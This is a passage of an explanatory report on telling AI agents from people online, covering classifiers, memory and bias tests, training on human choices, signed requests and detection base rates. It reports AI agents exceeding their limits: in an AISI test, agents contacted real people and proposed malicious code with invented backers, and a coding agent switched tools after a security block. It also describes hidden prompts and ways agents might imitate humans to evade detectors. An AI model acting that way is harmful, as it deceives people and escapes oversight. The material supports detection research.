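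Lugoloobi and colleagues partly ruled this out. They ran three open models under two serving programs, the software that loads a model and answers requests. A classifier trained on one program's sessions scored 0.83–0.84 on the other's, where guessing would give 0.33. Without timing data, using only the content of the actions, it still scored 0.70–0.73. The models evidently made different choices about where to click, when to scroll and which keys to press. The researchers didn't vary the hardware or its location, so the timing differences may still depend on both.

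One result suggests that the conditions of a run can strongly affect the classifier's scores. The classifier recognised Qwen3.5-27B with scores of 0.91 and 0.97 on the two sets of Wikipedia questions, but the score fell below 0.02 when it was trained on one set and tested on the other. The model's habits are unlikely to change that much between two such similar sets, so something about the runs, such as the speed of the server, may have differed.

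More capable models weren't consistently harder to recognise. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% of one set of questions correctly, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model specialised in operating computers, answered only 3% correctly. Across all 14 models, the correlation between accuracy and how easily a model was recognised was 0.14, which is not distinguishable from zero with so few models.

### Does any of it come from training data?

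Some of the data used to train these agents leaves out human movement. For *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded people doing 22,625 tasks on their own computers. A typical task produced thousands of small mouse and keyboard events, which the researchers' software reduced to an average of 18.6 steps. The software kept only the start and end of each pointer movement, merged scrolling in one direction into a single action and joined consecutive key presses into text. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) similarly turned 39,000 tutorial videos into about 1.5 million separate actions.

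Pointer movement therefore meets the first two premises of the argument from gap to tell, since people produce it and the training data omits it. But the website receives no pointer path because the harness accepts only a destination. Even if developers restored every recorded path and trained a new model on them, the model would still have to output "click at (640, 412)", and the page would receive the same three events.

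Training data could matter more for the actions a model does choose. The *OpenCUA* recordings include people's mistakes, but an automatic check marks wrong or unnecessary steps, and training skips them. The model learns to notice wrong clicks but not to make them. If agents open fewer wrong menus than people, this could be one reason, and more lifelike pointer movement wouldn't change it. The same goes for the order in which an agent clicks, which the next section covers along with limits of memory and choice. None of these studies compared how often agents and people click on the wrong thing.

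The differences between models are weak evidence of a training effect. In one set of shopping tasks, the classifier recognised two Qwen3-VL models of different sizes with scores of 0.74 and 0.75. When it had to name only the model family, the score for Qwen3-VL rose to 0.91, so it had mostly confused the two models with each other. Models from one developer probably share much of their training data, which could give them similar habits. But these two also share a design and may run at similar speeds, which could explain the confusion instead. The other families with two models in the test showed no comparable gain on those tasks.

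A direct test would change the training and keep everything else the same. UI-TARS-1.5-7B would be a good place to start because its developers made it by training Qwen2.5-VL further on computer use. Lugoloobi and colleagues recognised it with scores of 0.83 to 0.92, but they didn't include the original Qwen model. Running both models in the same harness on the same server would show what the extra training had added. To isolate the effect of one kind of example, such as the skipped mistakes in *OpenCUA*, researchers would need to train two copies of the same model, one with those examples and one without.

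### What a change of software can do

Training a model can't remove a harness artefact, because the harness produces it after the model has answered. Changing the line of Skyvern's code that types only the last 20 characters would change the trace immediately, without training or new data.

Sometimes the harness offers more than one way to act, and the model can choose between them. In the forum task, all seven agents were instructed to type their reply and not paste it. Claude for Chrome, which normally fills in a field at once, switched to individual key presses. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet kept pasting, either because their models didn't follow the instruction, which better training could fix, or because their harnesses had no command for typing, which training can't change.

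The switch also shows how a software change can replace one sign of automation with another. Claude for Chrome's key presses came less than a millisecond apart, about 200 times as fast as the students'. A detector that checked only whether key presses were present would have missed the agent, but one that measured the time between them would have caught it easily. The disguises that researchers have tried either failed or stopped working once they retrained the detector, though nobody has tested this across the full range of agent software.

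The lack of pointer paths in training data would start to matter if a harness let the model control the pointer continuously. The model would then have to produce a path as well as a destination, and data that records only the start and end points of each movement would give it no paths to imitate.

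## Human limits of memory and choice that agents do not show

Someone filling in a form may have to copy an eight-digit booking number from another page. They may read it, switch pages, forget the last three digits, go back, and then type two of them in the wrong order before noticing the mistake. The finished form contains only the correct number. The forgetting, repetition and backtracking behind a decision are seldom recorded, like the false starts that writers delete. Psychologists study these steps through process features, such as the order of clicks, which measure how someone did a task rather than whether they got it right.

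Pretraining data therefore underrepresents how people reach decisions. But more data on forgetting might not make agents forget, because the booking number, like the client's name in the earlier example, stays in the text the model is processing.

### Recalling a list of digits

In a digit span test, people see or hear a list of digits and repeat it in order, and the lists get longer until they fail. Adults manage about seven digits on average, or five if they have to reverse the list. In *Investigating a Metrical Hebb Effect for lists of words*, people who heard lists of words made the fewest errors at the beginning and end and often swapped items in the middle with nearby ones. *A cognitive nose?*, a review of research on memory for smells, reports that people are less likely to confuse two items the further apart they are in the list. A typical human error would be to repeat 5 2 9 4 7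 1 8 3 as 5 2 9 7 4 1 8 3.

Language models rarely make such errors. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that six open models from 2024 repeated lists of 50 digits almost perfectly, though smaller models got worse at reversing lists of more than 15 to 20 digits. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The people recalled 6.88 digits on average, while every model recalled lists of up to 20 without a mistake. The models were also close to perfect on the other tasks, such as remembering a story or a map.

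Models share some human memory effects. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make errors in a similar pattern to people, but make fewer of them, and that similar items interfere less with one another. The most useful sign of a machine in a memory test is therefore probably a score too high for a person. Schug and Lake (2026), in *Are they human?*, propose using such tasks to check that participants in online studies are people.

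### Instructions to act forgetful

Making mistakes on purpose may not be enough for a model to pass as human. Schug and Lake could distinguish models from online participants even after telling the models to imitate the limits of human working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind while using it. They did this by fitting a mathematical model of human recall to the answers.

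Wang and colleagues tried two kinds of instruction to make models' memory more like people's. Asking models to act like a participant in a psychology experiment made no difference to any model's digit span, and reminding them that people have limited memory and make mistakes helped only a few models. On a task about which city each of several people lives in, both instructions made GPT-5.4's scores less like people's. The instructions helped most models when they had to retell a story. GPT-5.4 was no better at simulating human memory than less advanced models.

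Changing the software around the model to limit what it could use worked better. The software made the model summarise the material in at most four notes and then answer from the notes alone. This brought the distribution of scores much closer to the human one on several tasks, especially digit span, without any new training data.

The mistakes still gave the models away. The table shows how people and models failed on digit lists, with results averaged across models.

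| Who recalled the digits | Wrong answers with the right number of digits | Chance that a digit is wrong if the one before it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 71% |
| Models reminded of human limits | 87% | 56% |
| Models limited to four notes | – | 94% |

The reminded models often repeated the whole list with one or two digits changed in the middle, as in 5 2 9 4 6 1 8 3. The models with notes often stopped early, as in 5 2 9 4. People's errors tend to come in runs, probably because swapping two neighbours makes both wrong and skipping a digit shifts all the later ones. If wrong answers were independent, an observer who looked only at their length would need about 19 of them on average to favour a reminded model over a person by 100 to 1.

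An agent can also imitate human timing without getting the details right. In *Of Bots and Men*, Link, Özüdoğru and colleagues had an agent do a reading task in which participants build a sentence by repeatedly choosing which of two words can come next. They asked it for human-like reaction times and about 95% accuracy, and its averages closely resembled people's. But it exaggerated the pauses people make at the ends of sentences, and it didn't slow down at a difficult point where people do.

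A detector that combined these measures caught every agent run. When Link and colleagues told the agent to imitate people on all the measures the detector used, the detector still caught 90% of runs and flagged no people. They don't report the number of runs, so the 90% could be quite imprecise. A version of the detector trained only on people, without examples of agents, also caught every agent, but 65% of its flags were wrong.

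### The same score by a different route

The broadest comparison of how people and agents do tasks is the Process Turing Test, which Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) describe in *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*. Three of the four researchers work for Proof of Human, a company that works on proof of humanity, so they have a commercial interest in such tests.

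The test has 30 tasks, mostly from psychology, each lasting less than a minute. They include digit span, mentally rotating shapes, and selecting pictures as in a CAPTCHA. Rmus and colleagues collected results from 97 people and 150 runs by agents, 50 each with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave every participant one score per task, such as accuracy or points won, and calculated several process features, which for digit span included how often the participant swapped digits and how well they remembered the beginning, middle and end of the list.

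On 13 of the 30 tasks, the agents' scores didn't differ significantly from people's. On those tasks, a classifier that used only the score had an average AUC of 0.55, close to guessing, while one that used process features reached 0.88. In the CAPTCHA tasks, for example, people and agents were about equally accurate but clicked on the pictures in a different order.

The 0.55 is less informative than it looks, because Rmus and colleagues selected those 13 tasks for having similar scores. The process classifier also used several numbers while the other classifier used one, and some of those numbers were scores for parts of a task, such as accuracy on easy and hard items. Even with these caveats, the 0.88 shows that similar overall scores can hide large differences.

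An AUC of 0.88 is too low to rely on a single task. If the classifier's scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of people would catch only about a quarter of agent runs. Combining tasks should help, but possibly not by much. Three independent tasks of this strength would give an AUC of about 0.98, but a classifier that Rmus and colleagues trained on three tasks reached 0.89. Recognising eight models made that classification harder, and the three tasks may have been weaker than average.

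It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the models' decisions. Some features measure how precise or smooth pointer movements are, and the harness heavily affects both. The agents received still screenshots, which put them at a clear disadvantage in tasks with moving images, such as judging which way a figure made of dots is walking. Rmus and colleagues expect agents to catch up on these tasks as models get better at processing video. This uncertainty affects the 17 tasks with different scores more than the 13 with similar ones.

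The instructions differed as well. In one task, participants turn over numbered tiles to find out which of two rows has the higher average. People read that each tile costs points and that they should keep the cost down, but the agents' prompt contained only the question of which row was higher. Unless the screenshot showed the cost, an agent had no reason to stop early, so if it turned over more tiles than people did, that wouldn't show that it lacked a human habit. In a test of visual memory, people had to remember where coloured squares had been, while the agents received the picture together with the question and so didn't need to remember anything.

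### What the answers alone can show

A detector can identify a machine from its answers alone if it looks at which answers were given and not just at how many were right. *Just Be Human* (Dgani, Geva and Goldstein, 2026) used 11 questions from research on cognitive biases, the systematic ways in which people's judgements depart from logic or probability. One asks for the next colour on a roulette wheel after four blues in a row. Another asks people to choose between a sure loss of $800 and an 85% chance of losing $1,000.

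The study used answers from 914 people and 12 models, including ChatGPT 6 Astra and Claude 5.0 Opus. It also included a system that Sean Westwood designed to pass as a human survey respondent, which gives each simulated person a background and a memory of earlier answers. For each test, the classifier was trained without one model or system and then had to separate that one from people. The average AUC was 0.993, and for Westwood's system it was 0.983. A threshold that caught 95% of the machine's answers wrongly flagged 1.3% of people on average, or 1.9% when the classifier used only the three most informative questions.

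This result is much stronger than the 0.88 from process features and needs no record of clicks or timing. It also weakens the claim that process matters more than output. Rmus and colleagues reduced the output of each task to a single score, which discards most of what an answer contains. People can misjudge a probability in ways typical of people, while a model misjudges it differently.

Some of the questions may test knowledge or arithmetic more than bias. One is how many different committees of two can be formed from ten people. The answer is 45, which a model can easily calculate but many people will guess wrongly. Dgani and colleagues don't say which three questions were the most informative, so the classifier may partly have been detecting respondents who knew the answers. For most of the models, they also combined answers from separate conversations, whereas people answered all 11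 questions in one sitting. This difference is unlikely to explain the result, because Westwood's system also answered in one sitting.

In at least one way, the test made machines harder to detect than they would be in practice. Gemini 3.6 Flash initially avoided a direct answer to one question 90% of the time, and the researchers kept asking until it gave one. They also removed the "I don't know" option from Westwood's system, because 84 of its 200 simulated people had used it at least once and no real person had. Those answers would have revealed the system as a machine, although feigning ignorance can help a machine pass as human in conversation.

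### Training on human decisions

Psychology experiments record the steps of a decision, which ordinary text lacks. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments and described each experiment in words. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices and called the result Centaur. The geometric mean of the probabilities Centaur assigned to people's actual choices was 64%, compared with 56% for the original Llama. Centaur also predicted choices better than the original Llama in experiments unlike those in its training data, including one on logical reasoning.

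Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person throughout a task. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, and halfway through, the better machine becomes the worse one. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right nearly every time, because people change machines only occasionally. But if the same program played by itself, it would never switch from the first machine it chose.

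Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a similar weakness in Centaur. It predicted choices in a task of this kind better than Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted less clearly to the change, and in some runs it never switched. The comparison data for this task came from a simple simulation of learning, not from people. But in a card-sorting task where the rule changes without warning, Centaur kept to the old rule, and lost track of the right one, considerably more often than real people did.

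Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur on its own in another slot-machine task, where it won about as many points as people and explored the options to a similar degree. In the same task, Namazova and colleagues found that it didn't reproduce how people's choices change with the number of turns left. Centaur can evidently match people on some averages without making the same choices.

Rmus and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on Centaur, ran the clearest test of whether targeted data can teach models to choose as people do. The three tasks, all usable as text, were the card-sorting task, the task with numbered tiles, and a gambling task with four decks of cards. They trained a classifier to distinguish the 97 people from eight models that had no special training on human decisions. It classified as human at most 8% of runs by the three frontier models, and between 3% and 18% of runs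 by the five smaller open models.

They then trained the open models on human data in two ways. The first trained a model to imitate each action a person took. The second also trained it to match statistics of whole runs, such as how often people repeat a choice after winning. The table shows the share of runs that classifiers labelled as human. The last two rows are averages over five model sizes.

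| Training on human data | Features used in whole-run training | Other features of the same task | A different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur, many experiments | 44% | 43% | – |
| Single actions in one task | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| Whole-run statistics in one task | 66% | 39% | 20% |

Whole-run training clearly worked for the statistics it targeted, but it lost most of its advantage over imitating single actions on other features of the same task. On a different task, the choice between the two methods made almost no difference. A model may learn how often people stay with a deck of cards without learning anything that would help it predict when people stop turning over tiles.

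Larger models didn't transfer the habits better. After whole-run training, the share taken for human on a different task was 31% for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and 18% for the largest, with 70 billion. The three sizes in between scored 21%, 10% and 19%. The largest model had reached 91% on the features used in training, so a high score on those features is a poor predictor of performance on a different task.

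Transfer was poor, but there may have been some. Rmus and colleagues also measured the distance between each model's average on a feature and the human average, in units of the typical spread. On a different task, the models trained on whole runs were 0.66 units away on average, while the three frontier models were between 1.07 and 1.65 units away on the same set of tasks.

The 66% pass rate probably overstates how hard the trained models would be to detect. The classifier wasn't trained on examples of their behaviour, and detectors of fine-tuned writing improved greatly once researchers trained them on examples of it. Rmus and colleagues also don't report what share of real people passed, so it isn't clear how close 66% is to the human rate. The standard for human behaviour came from 97 people, all recruited through one site.

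The experiment used only three tasks, so it can't show how training would transfer to something more varied, such as browsing a shop. It also didn't include a memory task. The closest evidence on memory comes from Wang and colleagues, who put the complete results of five people in GPT-5.4's prompt. Examples from either a digit span test or a word recognition test made the model's results on that test more human but barely helped on the other, although both tasks depend on working memory. The pattern is the same, although this was prompting rather than training.

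Training on a wider range of experiments might work better. Centaur, which had no special training for these three tasks, passed about as often on the features that whole-run training had left out as on the others. Researchers could test this by training one model on a few kinds of experiment and another on many, with the same total number of choices, and then comparing them on kinds that neither had seen.

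### People who use aids

The idea of catching machines by what people can't do predates these studies. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Bot or Human?*, looked for single questions that would expose a chatbot. Some relied on weaknesses of the models then available. GPT-4 counted a letter in a string correctly only 21% of the time, while people always did, but it reached 100% when asked to write a program to do the counting. Others relied on human weaknesses. People passed 6% of tests that asked for long lists or obscure facts and 2% of those that asked for the product of two four-digit numbers, while the models passed 93–100%.

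Questions that are easy for machines but hard for people remain useful as models improve, though a model can imitate human ignorance. A more serious problem is that people can look up the answers. The study had only ten participants and gave them ten seconds per question to stop them from using a calculator or searching the web. Someone with more time could have scored as well as a machine.

A memory test can become much weaker at detecting machines if a few people write the answers down. Suppose 1% of people can repeat a list of 12 digits from memory and a machine always can. The machine is 100 times as likely as a person to answer correctly. If another 5% of people write the digits down, the ratio falls to about 17. Showing each digit only briefly makes writing harder, but people can still film the screen.

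Aids may also affect answers to the questions about cognitive biases, since people can calculate the number of committees or ask a chatbot. Dgani and colleagues excluded 43 people who took longer than 15 minutes, some of whom may have looked up answers. The false positive rate could therefore be higher among ordinary website visitors, who have no reason to answer from memory.

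## Identifying AI activity that nobody has authorised

Tells can help a website owner work out whether a visitor is a machine and, to a lesser extent, which machine it is, since a classifier can often recognise agent software it has seen before. But they don't show who is running the agent, which the owner may need to know to judge whether it has permission to be there. A customer booking one flight and a reseller buying up seats could use the same agent, and the page would log the same kind of typing and clicking from both.

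AI activity is unauthorised if the owner of the site, network or system hasn't permitted it, so measuring behaviour alone can't establish that activity is unauthorised. For example, an airline might let agents search for flights but not buy tickets, and it could change that rule overnight even if the agents' behaviour stayed the same.

### How many alarms are right

Suppose a site receives a million sessions, 1,000 of them from unsanctioned agents, and a detector catches 95% of all agents. The table breaks down the sessions the detector would flag. In the last row, another 50,000 of the million sessions come from agents the site permits.

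| False positive rate | Permitted agents | Alarms about people | Alarms about permitted agents | Alarms about unsanctioned agents | Share unsanctioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 9,990 | 0 | 950 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 999 | 0 | 950 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 50,000 | 949 | 47,500 | 950 | 2% |

A lower false positive rate helps a great deal when there are no permitted agents, but hardly matters when there are. In the last row, 98% of the alarms concern machines, so the detector is working as its developers intended. Even a detector that caught every agent and never flagged a person would raise 51,000 alarms, and only 1,000 of them would concern unsanctioned agents.

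### What a signature adds

A site needs information that doesn't come from behaviour to separate permitted agents from the rest. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes one source. An agent's provider holds a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address. The agent signs its requests with the private key and includes the address. The site fetches the public key to check the signature.

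A valid signature proves that somebody with a key published at that address signed the request. As Meunier and Major point out, it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether the request is authorised. The site still has to decide which addresses it trusts and what their agents may do. Once it has decided, it can stop raising alarms about permitted agents that sign their requests. If 90% of the permitted agents in the example did so, the share of alarms that concern unsanctioned agents would rise from 2% to 14%. If all of them did, the share would be 50%, and improving the detector would be worthwhile again.

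*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven had stable, published names and network addresses that a site could check. Signing is optional, so a missing signature is weak evidence that an agent lacks permission.

Many sites already give different treatment to agents that can't prove their identity. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, requested pages from the 10,000 most popular sites under various names, keeping the software and network address the same. When they used the name ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI's page reader uses, 21% of sites refused them a page that they served to an ordinary browser, compared with 5.7% when they used the name of an unknown bot.

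Some of those refusals were arguably correct, because the researchers weren't OpenAI and anyone can type "ChatGPT-User" into a request. Chen and colleagues also sent requests through Anthropic's own page reader, which uses a network address that Anthropic publishes. It received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to give the researchers' imitation of it, so many sites, or the companies that protect them, check identity before refusing. But 88% of the refusals of such page readers didn't appear in robots.txt, the file that lists what automated visitors may do on a site, so an honest operator often can't look up whether its agent is welcome.

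A signature also doesn't show whether an agent is doing the task it was given. If an airline's approved agent buys a ticket when its user only asked for prices, every request it sends will still have a valid signature. To discover the mistake, somebody has to compare a log of what the agent did with a record of what it was supposed to do.

### Agents that went beyond a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to make that comparison in July 2026, though it already knew which models were acting. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models that had open internet access. In 10 of those runs, AISI counted a total of 19 actions by agents against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious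 code to a public software project and invented people who pressed the project's maintainer to accept it.

AISI's general security monitoring exposed the activity on 28 July, when it raised an alert about traffic leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The agents had been acting outside the test since 25 July. After the alert, staff read the agent's log, found the malicious proposal and stopped all the runs within an hour. They found the other actions over the following days by scanning and reading the logs of every run.

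In AISI's account, telltale signs in wording, typing or clicking played no part. The maintainer refused the code, and a maintainer can refuse malicious code without knowing whether a machine wrote it. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, blames a lack of monitoring for this and several similar incidents. AISI kept logs but had no system that checked them while the agents ran. It is now introducing one.

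AISI also couldn't tell from the logs alone what the agents were permitted to do. It had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and it hadn't told them not to contact people, so its staff had to judge their actions against the purpose of the test. A written list of allowed actions would have made this easier, and software could have done some of the checking.

### Permitted agents that look like attackers

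Security software can also make the opposite mistake and treat an authorised AI agent as an intruder. *When AI agents look like attackers*, by the security company Sophos, analyses a week of alerts in June 2026 from Windows computers where people used coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The agents repeatedly set off rules that Sophos had written to catch intruders. Counted by computers affected, 56% of the blocked actions involved access to stored passwords and other credentials, and 29% involved running programs or commands.

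In one case, Codex tried to download the official Python installer using a Windows tool that attackers often misuse. The security software blocked several attempts, so the agent switched to a second tool, which the software also blocked. Sophos notes that changing methods after a failure used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script, but harmless agents now do it routinely.

These percentages don't give a false positive rate, because they cover only the agents' actions that triggered a rule. Sophos also couldn't confirm that every action was harmless. For example, Cursor tried to add a script that would run at startup, and the analysts couldn't see its contents.

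Even here, it can be hard to tell whether an agent had permission. One user had started Claude Code with a setting that lets it act without asking first, so they had agreed to whatever it did, but their employer may not have. A log could show who started the agent and what they asked for, but only the employer's policy could settle whether an agent may read saved passwords. Sophos plans to relax some rules for known agents but thinks other rules should still block them, since some actions are risky whoever takes them.

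### Secret accounts on Reddit

People outside an organisation rarely have its agents' logs. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that the AI claimed an identity or a personal experience in 43% of them. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that one account posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor.

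The researchers revealed the experiment themselves by writing to the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators told members on 26 April. According to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, the researchers wrote in their draft paper that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit's chief legal officer said neither the company nor the moderators had known about the experiment.

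Reddit had stopped many of the accounts, though. Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the researchers said they had started with 34. Within two weeks, Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of them, hiding their posts from everyone else. The other 13 carried on for months. In an announcement copied in the AI Incident Database, the moderators mention accounts that Reddit had removed for breaking its terms of service. This doesn't show that Reddit had recognised AI writing, because a new account can break those terms in many ways.

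Checking comments one at a time would have been a poor way to find them. By the researchers' count, the remaining accounts together posted 10 to 15 times a day in a forum with about 7,000 daily posts. A detector that caught 95% of AI comments and wrongly flagged 1% of human ones would have raised about 70 false alarms a day and found about 12 AI comments.

Checking whole accounts might have worked better, since the 13 accounts must have posted about 100 comments each on average. Half of the comments that Jaidka and Ahmed analysed were between 200 and 256 words long. People's comments probably vary more in length, but a moderator could notice the difference only by looking at many comments together.

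### AI answers in paid research

Researchers who pay people to answer questions online face a similar problem, and their estimates of AI use vary widely. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) also relied largely on copying and pasting as a sign of AI use. They estimated that under 10% of participants used AI on Prolific, a recruitment site for research, and over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Neither team could check who had used AI, and someone who pastes an answer may have written it in another program.

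*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) used logs instead of behaviour to measure AI use. It matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific participants with 712,930 of their study submissions and found that ChatGPT had helped with 1% of them. The true figure could be higher, because most of the participants also used other AI services, or lower for Prolific as a whole, because all of them used ChatGPT at least weekly. The logs are still much better evidence than a count of pasted answers.

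The logs also show that other checks had caught little of the AI use. Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions for payment, about the same rate as for other submissions. They paid for all 60 assisted submissions in which the instructions visibly prohibited AI and a payment decision was on record. About half of the assisted submissions involved answers such as ratings or multiple choice, which a text detector can't analyse. Even with the logs, Sehgal and colleagues usually couldn't tell whether the help was allowed, because they seldom knew each study's rules.

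The share of AI answers also differs between companies that supply survey participants, which affects how far a researcher can trust the same detector. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study in which under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies appeared to contain AI text, compared with about 16% of responses from a 13th. Prolific funded the study and built the detector.

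Prolific's *Authenticity checks* reports that one of its detectors had a false positive rate of 0.6% and a precision of 98.7%, meaning that 98.7% of its flags were correct. If both figures come from the same test, AI must have produced at least 31% of the test cases. At the same false positive rate, at most 97% of flags would be correct if AI produced 16% of responses, and at most 63% if AI produced 1%.

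Some agents can be identified without a detector. When Xu and Malkin gave surveys to agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity, the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys meant for people. A direct question about AI use is therefore worth including in a survey, although an answer of "no" is only weak evidence that no AI was used.

### Combining evidence

Several weak signs can add up to strong evidence if they are independent, as with a run of messages without swearing. Suppose two detectors each catch 95% of agents and wrongly flag 1% of people, and a site acts only when both raise an alarm. Together they catch about 90% of agents. The table uses the earlier example of a million sessions, with 1,000 unsanctioned agents and no permitted ones, to show how much the results depend on whether the detectors wrongly flag the same people.

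| Share of each detector's false alarms with a cause that sets off both | People flagged by both | Share of double alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90% |
| One in ten | 1,080 | 46% |
| Half | 5,020 | 15% |
| All | 9,990 | 8% |

A second detector raises the share of correct alarms from 9% to 90% if it is independent of the first, but adds nothing if it always makes the same mistakes. Missing pointer movements and missing mouse clicks, for instance, should count almost as one sign, because a person who uses only the keyboard doesn't move the pointer or click.

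Signs can also give different results because they detect different kinds of AI use. In their main study, Rilla and colleagues added an instruction in white text that people wouldn't normally see but software could read. Sixteen participants followed it, and only two of them also had a low score on a test for automated browsers. This may be because a person who pastes a question into a chatbot still uses the browser like anyone else. Requiring both signs would have missed 14 of the 16, while accepting either would have found more AI use but also caused more false alarms.

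Evidence can also build up over time. Sehgal and colleagues found that 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions, and they recommend combining signs for each worker across studies. The workers averaged about 1,750 submissions each. Over that many submissions, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would produce about 17 flags for a worker who never used AI. If it caught 95% of AI-assisted work, it would produce about 180 flags for a worker who used AI in a tenth of their submissions. These totals are easy to tell apart, even though a single flag is weak evidence about either worker.

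More observation also helps identify browsing agents, as it did for FP-Agent within a session. However, a site can combine sessions only if it knows they belong to the same visitor, and linking people's visits in this way reduces their privacy.

### People who are flagged repeatedly

Adding up flags over time is reliable only if a detector's mistakes are random, and for some people they aren't. Someone who relies on a keyboard or a screen reader, which reads a page aloud, may never move the pointer, and someone who uses dictation or autofill may always enter whole phrases at once. More visits from such a person would make a detector more likely to mistake them for a machine.

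A low average error rate can hide this. Suppose 2,000 of a million human sessions come from people who use screen readers, and a detector wrongly flags 800 of those sessions and 200 of all the others. Its overall false positive rate is 0.1%, but the rate for screen-reader users is 40%. These numbers are invented, because direct measurements for such groups are hard to find. The people in the FP-Agent study were all undergraduates at one university, so we can't tell from its results how the detector would classify a blind visitor.

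People can also follow hidden instructions and be mistaken for AI. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* warns that white text may produce false positives among participants who use dark mode, which can make the text visible. A screen reader works from a page's text, not its colours, so it might also read the instruction aloud, and the listener couldn't tell that it was hidden from other people.

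Early AI-text detectors were known for wrongly flagging people who wrote in a second language. Many relied on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and people with smaller vocabularies tend to write more predictably. The best current detectors shouldn't be judged by that history, because they flag very few human texts in English, but a low average doesn't show how often they flag second-language writers. If a detector flagged 10% of one such worker's honest answers, it would flag about 175 of 1,750 submissions, nearly as many as for the worker who used AI for a tenth of them.

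The more common problem now may be that a flag is correct but misleading. Rilla and colleagues note that some participants use AI to translate instructions or improve the wording of their answers. A detector could correctly flag a model's wording even though the opinion is the participant's. Xu and Malkin consider help with wording harmless to a study's results, but researchers can't distinguish it from answers that a model invented. Whether such help breaks a rule depends on the study's instructions, so researchers who want to allow translation need to say so.

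Sites and researchers can limit the harm by matching their response to the strength of the evidence. A flag might lead to a question or a human review, with a chance for the person to reply. But a ban or a refusal to pay should require more evidence than an unusual way of typing.

### Why a published tell may lose value

The signs that identify an agent can weaken even when nobody is trying to hide it. Developers update their agents to make them faster or more reliable, which also changes the traces they leave. Wang and colleagues saw ChatGPT Agent's browser properties change during the FP-Agent study, and they expect behavioural signs to weaken as agents become more like people. People who do want to hide their agents can also learn from published research which signs matter.

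People's language changes too. Rilla and colleagues cite research showing that spoken language has shifted since ChatGPT appeared, and they expect some people to start avoiding phrases that sound like AI. In the earlier example, a stock phrase appeared in 2% of a model's messages and 0.1% of people's, making it 20 times as common in the model's. If people start using it in 0.5% of messages, and a new version of the model uses it in 1%, it will be only twice as common in the model's. A detector still using the old ratio would wrongly flag many more people.

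Sophos has seen the same happen to a sign of human attackers. More than five years ago, it wrote a rule to detect a style of command formatting that attackers used to disguise malicious code. Coding agents now produce similar formatting in ordinary work, so Sophos has had to adjust the rule. Owners of detectors therefore need to keep testing them on current agents and a wide range of people. Signed identity doesn't become less reliable in this way, because only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, even though how the signatures work is public.
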